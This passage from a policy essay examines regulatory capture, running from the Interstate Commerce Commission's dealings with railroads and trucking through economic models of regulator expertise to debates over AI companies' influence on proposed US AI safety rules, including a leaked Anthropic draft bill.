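Freight prices are not decisive evidence either. Even writers who believe in capture accept that rates on short routes fell after 1887. Rates on long routes rose moderately and became steadier, which is MacAvoy's main evidence. But Gilligan and colleagues report that one critic questioned the statistics, and another argued that strong demand for transport had made the railroads' private cartels work better without the commission's help.

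Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture requires policy to move away from the public interest. If that interest was fair treatment for customers with no choice of railroad, the Act of 1887 moved policy toward it. The railroads later weakened the rules on purpose, but they did so by defeating the commission in court, which left it weak rather than captured. Its lack of railroad experts was not the main reason for its weakness. The railroads also had little to gain from capturing the commission, because it could not set minimum prices or keep out competitors.

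### 1906 to 1920: the commission against the railroads

After the Hepburn Act gave the commission power over maximum rates, it used that power against the railroads. In 1911 it refused their first general request for higher rates, and over the next few years it refused further requests or granted only a small part of them. Wholesale prices soared in 1916, but the commission kept resisting increases through 1917, and the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918, when the federal government was already running them.

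Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blamed these refusals for the long decline of American railroads. In his account, costs rose while rates stood still, so investors stopped funding new track and equipment. Huntington's figures support part of this. Freight rates stayed roughly in line with wholesale prices from 1908 to 1915, which suggests that the squeeze was mild until the wartime inflation and severe after it. But wholesale prices are only a rough guide to a railroad's costs, since wages or interest could have risen faster.

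The commission refused the higher rates because the railroads had not met its strict standards for justifying them, not because it knew their business better than they did. In the case it decided in 1911, Louis Brandeis, a lawyer for the shippers, argued that better management could save the railroads a million dollars a day, a figure the commission could hardly have checked. But the railroads were the ones asking for a change, so when they failed to persuade the commissioners, the old rates stayed in force.

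This counts against the claim that a regulator who cannot check a company will end up serving it. A regulator's ignorance hurts the company if the company has to prove its case before it can act. The commission also had help from shippers, who wanted the railroads to lose and supplied evidence and arguments. Huntington notes that the commission used its right to hire special counsel for general rate cases only in this period.

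The claim that the railroads captured the commission fails for these years, because policy moved away from what the railroads wanted. If Martin is right, policy may also have moved away from the public interest, since shippers needed a railroad system that could grow. His complaint would then be that the commission listened too much to shippers.

### 1920 to 1980: higher rates and fewer competitors

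The Transportation Act of 1920 made the commission responsible for protecting the railroads' earnings and let it set minimum rates. Unlike a maximum rate, which protects customers, a minimum rate can protect a railroad from its competitors. From then on, the commission could stop railroads from undercutting one another, which their pools had failed to do.

Huntington's main evidence of capture is a comparison of freight rates with wholesale prices, both set at 100 for 1913. From 1924 to 1929, freight rates stood at about 165 and prices at about 140. By 1932, prices had fallen more than 30 percent from their 1929 level, while freight rates had risen slightly. In 1945, rates stood at 173.8 and prices at 151.6. He called the gap the price of railroad support.

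The gap has other possible explanations. Congress had ordered the commission to aim for a fair return, and a railroad whose traffic collapses in a depression must spread its fixed costs over fewer shipments. The comparison also starts in 1913, when the commission was refusing rate increases. If those refusals had kept rates too low, some of the later gap was a correction. By 1950 the gap had disappeared, with rates at 229.5 and prices at 231.4. The commission did not always favor high prices. In 1936 it cut the coach fare from New York to Chicago overnight, from $32.70 to $18.20 (Langdon 1939, *Should the Regulation of Railroad Rates Be "Streamlined" Too?*).

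Revell also disputes that the commission was passive in the 1920s, arguing that its customs, procedures and precedents gave it considerable independence from outside pressure. When railroads fought over whether one had to share its tracks or terminals with another, the commission worked through hundreds and sometimes thousands of pages about local conditions, and it did not always side with the owner. In 1928 it required one railroad to keep sharing twelve miles of its main line. But these were disputes between railroads, so they are little evidence of how the commission would treat a competitor that the whole industry wanted to restrain.

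Trucks were such a competitor. They took the railroads' most profitable freight in the 1920s and 1930s, and anyone with a truck could enter the business. In 1932 the commission observed that almost nobody wanted federal control of truck rates to protect shippers. "The demand has been chiefly from the railroads," it wrote, and they wanted minimum rates rather than maximum ones. The commission endorsed regulation that year. Railroad representatives helped draft the bills. The main farm organizations opposed the bills, as did most industrial shippers and, at first, most trucking companies.

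The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the commission control over rates and entry in interstate trucking. Companies already in business could generally keep their routes, but a newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. Trucks carrying farm products were exempt, and the railroads later tried to have that exemption removed. In 1940 Congress extended the commission's control to barges and other water carriers. The railroads again supported the change, while farmers and most water carriers opposed it.

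Railroads also set many of their prices together, through associations called rate bureaus. The Supreme Court had held that the antitrust laws applied to railroads, and the Justice Department opposed the practice, but the commission considered it useful and legal. Between 1935 and 1948 the department brought eleven major antitrust cases against companies the commission regulated. According to Huntington, only one case began with information from the commission, and it concerned truckers. In 1948 the railroads won the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, which let the commission exempt rate bureaus from the antitrust laws.

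The railroads defended the commission in return. In 1950 President Truman proposed nearly the same reorganization for six regulatory agencies, giving more authority to a chairman of his choosing. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. The Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, by a much narrower margin. Huntington notes this second rejection in a footnote, although he wrote that the other five commissions did not escape reorganization.

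### What the protection cost shippers

In the 1950s, courts ruled that the farm-product exemption from trucking regulation covered fresh and frozen poultry, which gave economists a way to measure the cost of regulation. Thomas Gale Moore writes in *Trucking Deregulation* that the price of trucking poultry then fell by about a third. Poultry is only one kind of freight, but the trucks and roads had not changed, so regulation probably explains much of the difference.

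Clifford Winston's *Economic Deregulation* (1993) collected estimates of how customers fared after Congress loosened its control of trucking and railroads in 1980. In 1990 dollars, they gained about $15 billion a year from the changes in trucking and $7 billion to $10 billion a year from those in railroads. These figures depend on estimates of what prices and service would have been under the old rules, so they are less certain than a count of actual bills.

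By the same estimates, deregulation cost trucking companies nearly $5 billion a year, while railroads gained about $3 billion. The regulation that the railroads had helped to create had eventually come to protect their rivals. *The Effect of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (Kretovich, 1986) records that trucking managers and the Teamsters union, which represented many drivers, had opposed deregulation and warned of "cut-throat" competition.

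It had also become a burden on the railroads themselves. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarizes an article by Phillip Longman, who blamed decades of clumsy rate regulation for the industry's decline and pointed to its recovery after 1980. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Slow Train Coming?*, from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, likewise holds that a century of regulation nearly ruined the railroads. Buck disputes that deregulation simply worked, arguing that most favorable assessments focus on the 1980s and 1990s and give too little weight to what followed, when a few large railroads used their market power to cut costs at the expense of service, workers and safety. The case for ending control of entry into trucking is therefore stronger than the case for ending every duty the commission enforced on railroads.

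### Why capture succeeded after 1920

Trucking regulation comes close to meeting all three parts of the test. The public had an interest in cheap and reliable freight, and the shippers whom regulation was supposed to protect mostly opposed the law. Policy moved toward what the railroads wanted, and they had worked openly for it. Joseph Eastman, the commissioner who did most to promote the law, complicates the case. He was well known for wanting the government to own the railroads, so he was hardly acting on their behalf, and he may have sincerely believed that transport needed central planning. Even so, the railroads' lobbying and drafting probably caused an appreciable part of the shift.

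The 1948 exemption for rate bureaus meets the test on similar grounds. The evidence on general freight rates is weaker, because Congress had openly told the commission to protect the railroads' income. By the later estimates, the control of prices and entry in trucking was strong capture, since the public was better off without it. By the 1970s, however, its main defenders were the trucking companies. The same conclusion does not apply to the commission's rules against discrimination.

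Ignorance explains little of this. By 1935 the commission had almost fifty years of experience and a large expert staff, and its own report of 1932 had correctly identified who wanted truck regulation and why. In 1948 the Department of Agriculture asked it to investigate whether poor management was the reason for the railroads' latest request for higher rates. Brandeis had raised much the same question almost forty years earlier, when the commission knew far less, but this time it declined to investigate.

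The commission's power to set minimum prices and keep out competitors is a better explanation, because it made the commission worth capturing. It had fought the railroads when it could only hold prices down. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Carpenter and Moss's best example of capture, also controlled entry. But the ICC gained its new powers around the time farmers and shippers stopped defending it, so we can't tell from its history alone which change mattered more. Huntington emphasized political support. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, he defended his proposal to move the commission's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, where the secretary would guide its policy. The move would have changed whom the regulators answered to but left their knowledge of railroads much the same.

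Knowledge did matter in one respect. Huntington observed that the commission depended more on the railroads' cooperation as its work expanded. No matter how many experts it employed, it needed the railroads' accounts, forecasts and goodwill to decide which rates would give a whole industry a fair return.

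## How a regulator's expertise affects its independence

The ICC's history cannot show whether a lack of expertise causes capture, because too much else changed while the commission was gaining experts. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have tried to work out more exactly when expertise makes an agency independent and when it gives a company a reason to buy the agency's cooperation.

### Why ignorance might lead to capture

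When officials have to make a decision and only the company has the facts, they will usually rely on the company's facts, even if nobody bribes them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modeled this problem formally in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favors the firm.

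A made-up example, much simpler than McCarty's model, shows why. Suppose an agency must decide how many weeks of testing an AI model needs before release. The company knows the right number and always asks for four weeks less, so an agency that defers is wrong by four weeks. If the agency knows only that the right number is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 18, it can guess 14 and be wrong by two weeks on average, which is better than deferring. If the right number could be anything from 4 to 24, the same guess is wrong by five weeks on average, and the agency does better to defer.

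Suppose the agency could hire testers to find the right number, at a cost as bad as a three-week error. Hiring them would be worthwhile in the complex case, where the agency would otherwise defer to the company and be wrong by four weeks, but not in the simple case, where it could guess and be wrong by only two. An agency without the money or staff to do this will defer to the company on the subjects where expertise would have been most useful.

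Deferring to the company in the complex case serves the public better than a blind guess would, and is neither corrupt nor lazy. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is weak capture at most, and only if the company meant to bend the rule. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would instead presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies its industry favors, and require the agency to show that it did the best it could, which an agency without expertise could often do honestly.

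McCarty also found that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because the firm fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, a developer that could build an excellent test for dangerous abilities has a reason not to build it if a strict agency would respond to a bad result by ordering a long delay. A strict agency with no other source of knowledge may therefore learn less. It could order the developer to run the test, but it would have to know which test to ask for.

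McCarty (2013) recalls in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that after the financial crisis of 2007, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, separate investment banking from commercial banking, or tax financial transactions. Congress mostly took a middle course in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, leaving the structure of the industry alone and giving agencies more power and capacity to watch for fraud, predatory lending and risks to the whole financial system. A commission of lawyers could probably tell whether a bank had sold its investment arm, but to watch for risks to the whole system, officials have to understand what the banks hold and how it might fail.

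### Too little information, or too much

A company can also mislead an agency by giving it too much information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) summarizes her argument that because American law requires agencies to consider every submission, interest groups can flood officials with complex information until they get the policy they want.

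If a developer answers a proposed rule with 8,000 pages, an official who reads 30 pages an hour would need almost seven weeks of full-time work to read them once. A charity with a single analyst would need just as long before it could start its reply, and the deadline for comments might well have passed by then.

von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, also counts it as information capture when a company shares only selected evidence. Expertise helps a good deal against selection. An engineer might notice that the developer had tested its model without the software tools its customers will use, while a lawyer might see only a long and careful report. It helps less against volume, because experts have to read the pages too. There an agency may do better to limit the length of submissions or to put the burden of proof on the company. When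 the ICC refused rate increases before the First World War, the railroads gained nothing from evidence that failed to persuade it.

Officials can be captured even while sincerely trying to protect the public. Shapiro makes this point against the older theory of capture, in which officials mostly look after their own jobs and budgets. If nearly everything an agency reads comes from the industry, its honest conclusions will probably favor the industry.

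### Experts who share the industry's outlook

Kwak's main examples are financial regulators, who knew a great deal about finance. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over her credit card late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, Citibank then had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business for the state's favorable regulation. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for Citibank.

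The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further in trusting the firms it supervised, letting large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which made it easier for them to borrow more. In return, the SEC got new oversight powers, which according to Kwak it hardly used.

One can argue that a single set of rules on late fees makes credit cheaper, and Kwak doesn't claim that these decisions were plainly corrupt. But he thinks officials also came to favor the banks for reasons that had little to do with money or evidence. He calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen: officials trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially.

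Experiments show that the first two tendencies are real. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In another experiment, people offered more money to players who had been named "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect chosen the stars at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to a bank regulator's employee, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the regulator they worked for.

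Officials with and without technical expertise seem vulnerable to different kinds of industry influence. Kwak notes that people are especially likely to copy high-status people when a subject is hard to learn alone. A lawyer who meets a famous AI researcher is in that position. An official who is also an AI researcher has less reason to be impressed, but may have trained with the company's staff, and may go to the same parties and think of them as colleagues.

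It is hard to say how much this matters, because people in a laboratory game have little at stake and officials have many reasons for their beliefs. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy.

### The price of silence

A company has no reason to pay officials to hide something they don't know. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) builds a theory of capture on this fact. Its model has a company, an agency and Congress. Congress can see what the company spends but not whether its job was easy or hard. The agency sometimes finds evidence of this that would convince Congress, and it can either show the evidence or claim that it found nothing. It cannot forge evidence, so if it finds nothing, it can only say so.

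Suppose Congress allows the company $500 million to provide a service because the job might be hard enough to require that much. If the job is easy, the company needs only $400 million and keeps the rest. Congress would cut the allowance to $400 million if the agency proved that the job was easy, so the agency's silence is worth $100 million to the company.

The company cannot turn all of that money into something an official wants. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than the same amount in cash, and an official who believes in public service will dislike doing favors. If only a fifth of what the company spends reaches the official as a benefit, spending the whole $100 million would provide a benefit of $20 million. The deal is prevented only if honest reporting is worth at least $20 million more to the official than silence.

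Laffont and Tirole write this condition as

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Δ

where s₁ is what the official gets for reporting the evidence, s₀ is what the official gets for reporting nothing, and Δ is the value of silence to the company. The company must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official one dollar's worth of benefit. In the example 1 + λ is 5, so the gap between s₁ and s₀ must be at least 100 ÷ 5 = 20. If the gap were only $15 million, the company could spend $80 million, deliver a benefit of $16 million and still come out $20 million ahead.

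No government pays its civil servants $20 million bonuses, but the reward for honesty can include a promotion or a good reputation. A company can also reward silence without cash, and Laffont and Tirole list jobs after government service, friendship, freedom from public criticism, and help for the politicians who oversee the agency. Stricter laws make all of these harder for the company to provide. If only a twentieth of the company's spending reached the official as a benefit, a $5 million reward for honesty would be enough.

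Congress can also make silence less valuable by letting the company keep less of what it saves. If the company keeps only 60 cents of each dollar, an easy job leaves $60 million to hide, and the necessary reward falls to $12 million. The company then has less reason to cut its costs, but Laffont and Tirole conclude that a government worried about capture should accept this and use contracts that come closer to simply repaying a company's costs.

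If the agency were ignorant, the company would not have to pay a bribe and would still keep the $100 million, because Congress would go on paying for a hard job. Congress can always disregard the agency's reports, so in this model a corruptible expert agency does no worse than an ignorant one, apart from the cost of running it.

That conclusion assumes that Congress is trying to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification, and that officials cannot forge evidence. An AI agency's experts might well be able to do something close to forgery. If they announced that a dangerous model was safe, customers and other governments might believe them, whereas few people would rely on the same announcement from an agency run by lawyers.

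Laffont and Tirole also take the agency's chance of finding evidence as given, determined by its budget, but a company would want to cut that budget. If the agency has an even chance of discovering that the job is easy, the company stands to lose $50 million on average, so it could profitably spend almost that much on persuading politicians to leave the agency short of investigators. Shapiro lists taking money away from agencies among the ways that capture happens, so an agency's ignorance can be a result of capture as well as a cause.

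In this model, whether rival interest groups keep an agency honest depends on what the rivals want. Suppose a factory pollutes in proportion to its output. When Congress is uninformed, it chooses terms under which a factory with high costs produces less, and so pollutes less. Environmentalists may then prefer Congress to stay uninformed, which gives them, like the company, a reason to reward the agency for staying silent. If the question is instead how much pollution the factory could afford to clean up, environmentalists gain when Congress learns the truth and have no reason to hide it. The same is true of buyers who want more of the product at a lower price.

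Carpenter and Moss criticize Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation for offering no empirical tests, and say its models have only limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. Later theorists have kept the central idea. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models agency experts who can sometimes hide evidence and who serve only briefly, while the firm deals with the government repeatedly.

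### Why officials would bother to learn

Laffont and Tirole assume that someone at the agency has the skill to find evidence. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why anyone would acquire it. Much of what an official must learn, such as the agency's records and the details of a policy, has little value in any other job. Other jobs usually pay more, and after years of study the official may be dismissed or have to carry out a policy they dislike.

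The model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay and working conditions. Slackers never acquire expertise, because it takes effort and doesn't benefit them, and they leave when a better job comes along. Zealots will acquire expertise if they expect to be able to use it.

Suppose that learning the subject takes a zealot 8 units of effort, and that making well-informed decisions brings a benefit of 5 units for each term in office. A zealot who expects to serve one term won't learn, because the benefit is smaller than the effort, but one who expects to serve two terms will, because the benefit rises to 10. Job security therefore encourages learning, but the official also needs discretion, or some freedom to choose policy. Without it, an expert would have to make the same decisions as a novice, so learning would bring no benefit even over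 two terms. Discretion also has to make up for the higher salary the official could earn elsewhere.

The legislature therefore gives experts power in exchange for their expertise, and the experts use some of that power to move policy toward what they want. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature cannot get the neutral experts reformers have long hoped for unless its officials happen to share its aims.

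Congress could try to prevent capture by writing rules on prices and access so detailed that an AI commission had only to apply them. A company would then have few decisions to influence. But if Gailmard and Patty are right that officials develop expertise when they have discretion to use it, nobody at the commission would have much reason to learn about AI, and Congress would have no one to ask when the rules stopped working. The ICC commissioners who learned on the job, by contrast, had six-year terms and a vague standard of reasonableness to interpret.

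Regulators who care about policy ("zealots") ought to be harder for a company to buy than those who do not ("slackers"), because the company must compensate them for giving up the policy they want as well as for their pay. But zealots are not necessarily hostile to the industry. Someone who studies AI out of enthusiasm for it may want companies to move faster than Congress wants them to.

Gailmard and Patty exclude skills that officials can take to other jobs, because the labor market already rewards people for learning them. Many AI skills are portable in this way. An official who learns to find hidden abilities in a model can sell that skill to a developer, so even a slacker might learn it, but officials with such skills are harder to keep. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude that an agency needs quite different rules on pay and promotion depending on whether private employers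 value what its staff have learned.

### Officials who leave for the industry

Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, according to figures Kwak cites. Many people assume that officials who hope for such jobs go easy on their future employers. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who said that contractors offered positions to officers who had shown that they appreciated the industry's problems. But an employer might also want to hire an official who has proved a formidable opponent.

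Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas on lawyers at the SEC, in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading financial accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later left for private firms should have pursued their cases less aggressively if they were doing favors for future employers, and more aggressively if they were building and displaying skill. On the whole, the results fitted the skill explanation, though the tests could not rule out favors in some cases.

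Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to others. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. The resulting patents were also of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

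Differences between the two jobs may explain the results. When a lawyer wins a hard case in court, the city's law firms can see it, and those that defend clients against the SEC need people with that skill. An examiner impresses hardly anyone by rejecting a weak application but does the applicant a favor by approving it. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the job market makes officials tougher when their good work is public and employers want to hire for the skill it shows.

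Von Knebel reports similarly mixed evidence. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, while others find that commissioners who later join the industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office. A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs would give them less reason to favor companies that might hire them, but it would also discourage some of the people an AI agency most needs from joining.

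An AI agency could have both kinds of job. A tester who publishes a method for finding a dangerous ability becomes more employable by doing the work well. An official who decides in private whether a developer's safety report is good enough is in a position much like the patent examiner's.

### What each kind of ignorance invites

The five lawyers on the imaginary commission lack several kinds of knowledge, and a company would exploit each gap differently. Their lack of technical knowledge exposes them to information capture by selection and to cultural capture through status. They cannot sell their silence about a dangerous ability because they will never find it, but the ability stays hidden from the public either way. They are less likely to think of the developer's engineers as colleagues, and they have no engineering skills to sell. But they could still leave to become lobbyists, whom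 companies hire partly for their contacts.

If commissioners don't understand the industry's economics, the company can exaggerate its costs or warn that a price cap will end investment. This can lead to corrosive capture, in which the commissioners weaken a rule they could safely have kept. Commissioners who don't know the true costs can't be paid to conceal them, but the company keeps the extra profit anyway. Here too, putting the burden of proof on the company can make up for some of the commissioners' ignorance.

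A commission of engineers would be weak in law rather than in technology. It might recognize a bad test at once but lose in court because it had kept a poor record or failed to answer an important comment. The company could also overwhelm it with submissions and procedural objections. Ignorance of the law doesn't seem to prevent any kind of capture, since the engineers would still know many things that a company would find worth paying them to hide.

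A commission that does not know how people use the product must rely on what the company says about its customers. This gap is often the easiest to fill, because customers can describe what happened to them, as merchants did for the ICC. But they cannot warn the commission about a capability of the product that nobody has used yet.

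## How AI companies influence the rules made for them

Most US federal rules for frontier developers are still proposals, so a company can try to influence what Congress writes, or whether it writes anything, and does not yet need to win over a regulator.

### What experts and news reports describe

Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

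| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding, computing power or posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
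| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, speaking invitations or other favors | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees said companies warned officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, and offered their own voluntary safety policies as a starting point for the law. Some companies also pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Rules on uses are external rules, so developers may welcome some of the external restraints proposed for them.

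A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also noticed that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The interviews don't show whether this was because the experts recognized rules that would not work or because they had absorbed the views of the industry, which funds some of their posts.

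Academic capture matters because universities are one of the few other sources of technical knowledge a commission could use. They often lack the computing power to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies for it. However, no interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with AI companies in the way Kwak thought bank regulators had come to identify with banks.

These counts show how many experts chose a channel from a list in early 2024, but not whether it changed any rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks at reported cases instead. The researchers drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were claims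 that regulation is red tape or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

Neither kind is enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that argues that regulation stifles innovation may be right. A company that breaks a privacy law may harm people, but it doesn't change policy unless officials let the violation pass. The total also depends on what journalists chose to report. It is good evidence that companies try many kinds of influence, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

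### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies generally must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. If companies used these comments for information capture, we might expect them to overwhelm officials with research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) checked this by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

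Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association six or seven, and a university nine or ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and cited far fewer research articles, government documents and laws.

This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research in public comments. But the study excluded reports attached to comments, so it would have missed an 8,000-page appendix. Its category of businesses was not limited to AI developers. It also counted citations, which cannot measure a developer's main advantage, its unpublished knowledge, such as test results it withholds.

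Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied but not how agencies used it. The earlier research they review on that question is mixed. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of an agency's references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other studies found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. If so, businesses may not need many citations to influence a rule.

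### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting weak rules, which would be corrosive capture, and also of wanting strict rules that only those companies can afford to meet.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the second charge. It compares the safety rules Amodei has proposed to a drug approval process that brand-name manufacturers designed and that no generic manufacturer could afford. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for a new technology tend to entrench the largest companies. The argument rests partly on Stigler's theory and partly on legislators having to guess where the technology is going. Dickinson would rather let courts apply long-standing law on injuries, contracts and fraud. The argument is a reason to be suspicious of new rules in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular proposal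 is self-serving.

Only three of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers were not yet seeking such an advantage because they had not managed to commercialize their products. That reason no longer holds. By September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic had recorded two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another interviewee said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That may still be true for frontier developers, but a badly written rule could also cover much smaller companies.

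The same bill can deserve criticism both for barely restraining large AI companies and for threatening to ruin small ones. Suppose a law requires a $5 million evaluation but makes it almost impossible for the government to block a model. The cost of the evaluation would equal 1 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and 50 percent at one that brings in $10 million.

### Anthropic's draft bill

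In October 2026, critics made both accusations about a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, after Politico published a confidential draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a federal court of an imminent risk of very large harm, and would override some state AI laws.

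Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim wrote that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security.

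The rule against deferring to the agency would hurt a government that knows less than the developer. Justice Stevens sided with the agency when he was confused, but a judge under this rule could not, and the developer would win because the government had failed to prove its case. Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the railroads bore it when they asked the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for higher rates.

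Sacks objected that the draft would cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. But Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies.

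Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that the draft bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not also limit regulation. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. He admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

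Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first. But he also took the risk of government abuse seriously, since the government had already acted against the company's Fable 5 model in an ad hoc way that did lasting damage. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want a judge involved besides wanting lenient rules.

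Finding the draft's weak points did not require an engineer. Calvin is a lawyer, and Charlie Bullock, who warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, works for LawAI, a legal research group. Both were reading legal text, which the five lawyers on the imaginary commission could do just as well. Judging Sacks's objection takes some knowledge of the industry's economics, because it depends on which companies will train models above the threshold in a few years.

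### What the evidence against Anthropic proves

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with the public interest, on which the critics disagree. Hashim wants the law to prevent catastrophes, while Sacks wants it to leave startups free to compete. A change that satisfies one, such as raising the computing threshold, could make the bill worse for the other.

Neither critic can yet show that policy has shifted, because neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, with which Hashim compares it, is law. Hashim fears that a weak federal law would override stronger state laws and leave only Congress able to strengthen the rules, which would be a real shift but hasn't happened. Anthropic's influence also seems limited so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the new proposals Amodei published at the end of November met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

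Anthropic wrote the draft and circulated it privately, which is strong evidence of industry action, but the company's intent is much less clear. A company might write the same text because it wanted lenient rules, feared arbitrary treatment by the government, or was guessing what Congress would accept. The Washington Examiner says its argument holds "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations," but anyone who alleges capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition can't set motives aside.

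In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for well-considered regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. On X, he called it "an overly simplified picture of the world" to treat all regulation as capture, since many people see regulation as a way to constrain corporate power. This is a fair answer to someone who objects to any rule that a company supports, but not to Hashim, who wanted a stronger bill.

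There can be no evidence that Anthropic influenced a law until one passes. If Congress passed a law with the same court procedure and override of state law as the leaked draft, the draft would be important evidence that Anthropic helped bring it about, much as the railroads' work on the trucking bills was for their influence in 1935.

### Whether an agreed slowdown would work like a cartel

Amodei's September essay also said that developers must improve their models more slowly. Sacks replied that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried the sharper charge that the developers wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel." Karpf, who supports regulation, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

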